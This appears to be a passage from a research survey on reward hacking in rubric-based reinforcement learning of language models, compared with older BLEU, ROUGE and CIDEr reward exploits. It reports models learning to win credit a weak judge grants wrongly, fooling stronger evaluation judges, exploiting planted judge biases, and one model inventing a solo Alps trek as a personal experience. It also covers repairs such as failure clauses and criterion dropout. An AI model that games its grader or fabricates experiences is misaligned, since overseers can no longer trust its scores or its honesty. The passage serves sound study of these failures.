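Captioning networks learned to end captions at "with a" because the reward program discarded the end token. A rubric can omit something just as important. In the study of 300 medical cases, researchers added a needless high-risk test to the answers, and the reward barely changed (+0.3 points) because no criterion forbade the test.

The repair added a failure clause to each group of criteria, a sentence naming a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the whole group fail. With these clauses and rewritten groups, the needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points. The effect on the finished model was smaller. Appropriateness was 36.8 with the clauses and 34.5 without them, and results varied by one to three points between runs.

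A general list of things to avoid may not help much. The rubrics used by Gunjal and colleagues included "pitfall" criteria for likely errors, but the HealthBench score was 37.2 percent with or without them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a language model to predict which mistakes another model will make. In captioning, restoring one symbol removed every broken ending, but nobody can list all the ways in which medical advice can go wrong.

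A rubric's designer can easily miss something, as shown by an example that Huang and colleagues present as a success. Asked when in its life it had felt most alive, the model said before rubric training that it has no such experiences. After training on a rubric for plain, authentic storytelling, it described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The rubric rewards a natural voice and concrete sensory details but has no criterion for whether the story is true.

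*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes to find and repair such gaps before training starts, whereas most other remedies act during training.

### Gains that depend on the grader

Dialogue systems of 2019 did well with the simulated user they had trained with and much worse with others. Judges can play the same part. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited and counted how many of these credits a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected:

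| Training judge | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training, the model trained with the weak judge mostly learned to get credit it had not earned. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

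Yang and colleagues saw the same divergence on a harder selection of HealthBench questions. The training judge's score climbed to 72 percent, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined. A difference in strictness could explain the gap between the scores, but it would not by itself make one fall while the other rises.

They tried a simple repair. At each step their program drops a random part of every rubric, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing in some steps. All responses to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training, for the 8-billion-parameter model:

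| Criteria dropped | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Each setting had only one run.

A better judge cannot fix a bad rubric. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of models compare the untrained model with the one trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent without it.

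The outcome varies with the task, and with the grader. In the experiments with weighted sums, two judges without a rubric compared trained and untrained models in four areas. This is how often each preferred the untrained one:

| Area | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Almost all the gains in writing held up under both judges, and the researchers do not know why. In science, whether training appears to help or harm depends on the judge. Both judges are language models, and human graders could settle the disagreement.

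A second language model may share the first one's weaknesses, as COMET and xCOMET do. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which judges that reasoned before scoring were harder to fool in the usual way. The model being trained instead learned to write texts that also fooled the stronger judge kept for evaluation, and its win rate in creative writing was 89.6 percent.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to study reward hacking under controlled conditions. *Checking the Checkers* reports that models began to exploit six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A flaw in the reward affects training only if the model happens to write something that benefits from it, just as rewarding good translations has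 little effect if the policy almost never samples them.

### Loss of diversity

Training on BLEU made translation systems concentrate more probability on their likeliest words, and rubric training can do the same. In science, the average entropy of Yang and colleagues' model late in training was 0.295 with the full rubric and 0.347 when the program dropped criteria at random. It was 0.356 when the program dropped similar criteria together, which stopped a near-copy of a dropped criterion from rewarding the same habit. Lower entropy went with the template answers, though it is not harmful in itself.

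Counting distinct words can miss a loss of diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared a base model with later versions, one of them trained to reason before answering. On story prompts, that version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Similarly, captioning networks had produced more new captions without a richer vocabulary. The paper's results are weak evidence against rubrics in particular, because the later versions went through several kinds of training. One version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept nearly all its diversity, but it had no reward for creative writing.

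*RISE-RL* (2026) tests creative writing more directly. Ordinary rubric training made a small model's stories less coherent and worse in style. A method that guides the model selectively during training improved every measure of quality and raised diversity by 5.8 percent over the untrained model. The fall in coherence and style conflicts with the judges' strong preference for rubric-trained writing in the table above, so the effect probably depends on the rubric and on how researchers measure quality.

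### Earlier repairs and their counterparts

A KL penalty now usually serves the purpose of Paulus and colleagues' mixed loss. It worked poorly against the decline in the appropriateness of medical answers. At a strength of 0.04, appropriateness recovered, but only because the model had moved back towards its untrained state on both measures. The mixed loss, by contrast, had kept part of the gain in ROUGE.

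Plain imitation did better than the weighted sum. Cross-entropy training on the answers supplied with the medical dataset raised appropriateness from the untrained model's 54.1 to 66.3, and it beat the weighted sum on HealthBench as well (35.1 against 31.9), but it lowered the score on a hard science test from 41.1 to 36.0. Chang and colleagues had also found that imitating good references could match reinforcement learning on BLEU.

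Composite metrics such as SPIDEr correspond to rubrics with many criteria, and both have the weakness of any sum, in which a high score on one part makes up for a low score on another. That is how the whale caption kept an above-average reward despite Pasunuru and Bansal's penalty. Several rubric systems use a veto instead. *CARE* (2026) gives the formula

reward = rubric score × s₁ × s₂ × …

where each s is 1 if the response respects a particular rule against gaming and 0 if it does not. One violation brings the reward to zero, however good the rest of the response is. Liu and colleagues' language check for translations worked in much the same way, and Guo and colleagues' restriction on word choice went further by making bad endings almost impossible to write.

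Strict conditions make rewards less informative, because if every response to a prompt fails, all get the same reward and GRPO learns nothing from them. In the work on failure clauses, merging all criteria into a single group gave about two thirds of the sampled sets of responses identical rewards, and coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

Dropping random criteria also has a precedent in Pasunuru and Bansal's work on summaries, which alternated between two rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends using a program for any check that a program can do, and handling repetition and wrong-language output separately. Captioners trained on SPICE produced repetitive text, and translators trained on MetricX produced text in the wrong language.

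### Where the comparison breaks down

Rubric-trained models rarely produce anything as broken as "In. . And. ." Their typical failure is a fluent answer in which the important part is missing or hard to find. Such broken output is rare partly because the judge can detect nonsense and partly because the models start from far better pretraining than the summarizers of 2017. None of these studies separates the two causes.

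Rubric criteria can also be specific to a prompt. Gunjal and colleagues found that one fixed list for every question, with items such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. BLEU and ROUGE are specific to a prompt only through their references. A judge can apply a rubric without a reference, and so can accept correct answers that nobody wrote down in advance. References still help when writing the rubric. HealthBench scores were 35.9 percent with rubrics written using references and 32.0 percent with rubrics written without them.

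The most useful difference may be that a rubric is easy to change. Huang and colleagues added their filter after seeing the exploits and used it in all later training. Researchers could revise metrics too, as they did with CIDEr-D, but a metric that many papers report has to stay fixed for their results to be comparable. A training rubric doesn't have this constraint. But someone has to notice the exploit first, because it can't be detected from the reward alone.

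### Influence and resemblance

Most of these parallels are visible only in hindsight. The papers by Gunjal, Huang, Mahmoud and Yang and their colleagues cite none of the experiments that used BLEU, ROUGE or CIDEr as a reward. The Mahmoud and Yang papers do cite Gao and colleagues on the over-optimization of learned reward models, and Yang and colleagues describe their own curves as showing the same pattern. They took the idea of dropping criteria from neuron dropout, a standard method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, not from the alternating rewards of 2018.

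Some influence is indirect. Researchers used KL penalties with sequence generators and chatbots before these became part of RLHF, and GRPO includes one. Direct links are easier to find in papers about metrics. Gehrmann cites both of Pasunuru and Bansal's papers on metric rewards in arguing that reward models and metrics are much the same thing. Chang and colleagues, who used BLEU itself as the reward, cite Lin's ROUGE paper.
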